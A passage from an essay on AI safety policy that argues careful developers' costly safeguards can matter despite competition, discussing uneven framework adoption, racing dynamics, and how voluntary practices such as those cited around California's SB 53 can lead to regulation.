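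METR's survey of safety frameworks showed that adoption is uneven. But a careful developer that fears falling behind can also loosen its rules, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause. This reduces both the safeguard's benefit and the slowdown it causes.

A small lead could grow, because investors favour the leader and a better model can help to build the next one, but rivals can also copy published ideas and hire each other's staff. People who make the argument accept that the leading developers have had similar capabilities despite their different attitudes to safety. When two developers have equally capable models, it is hard to dispute the premise that carelessness is dangerous.

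Research and regulation are also more closely connected than the argument implies. Legislators find it easier to require a safeguard that some company already runs at a known cost, and the sponsors of California's SB 53 made a similar point about voluntary frameworks. Adoption by one careful developer can be the first step towards a rule for all developers, if somebody then proposes one. An auditor who finds that a developer has adopted a costly safeguard should therefore also record what it cost, which competitors went without it, and whether those competitors had adopted it a year later.
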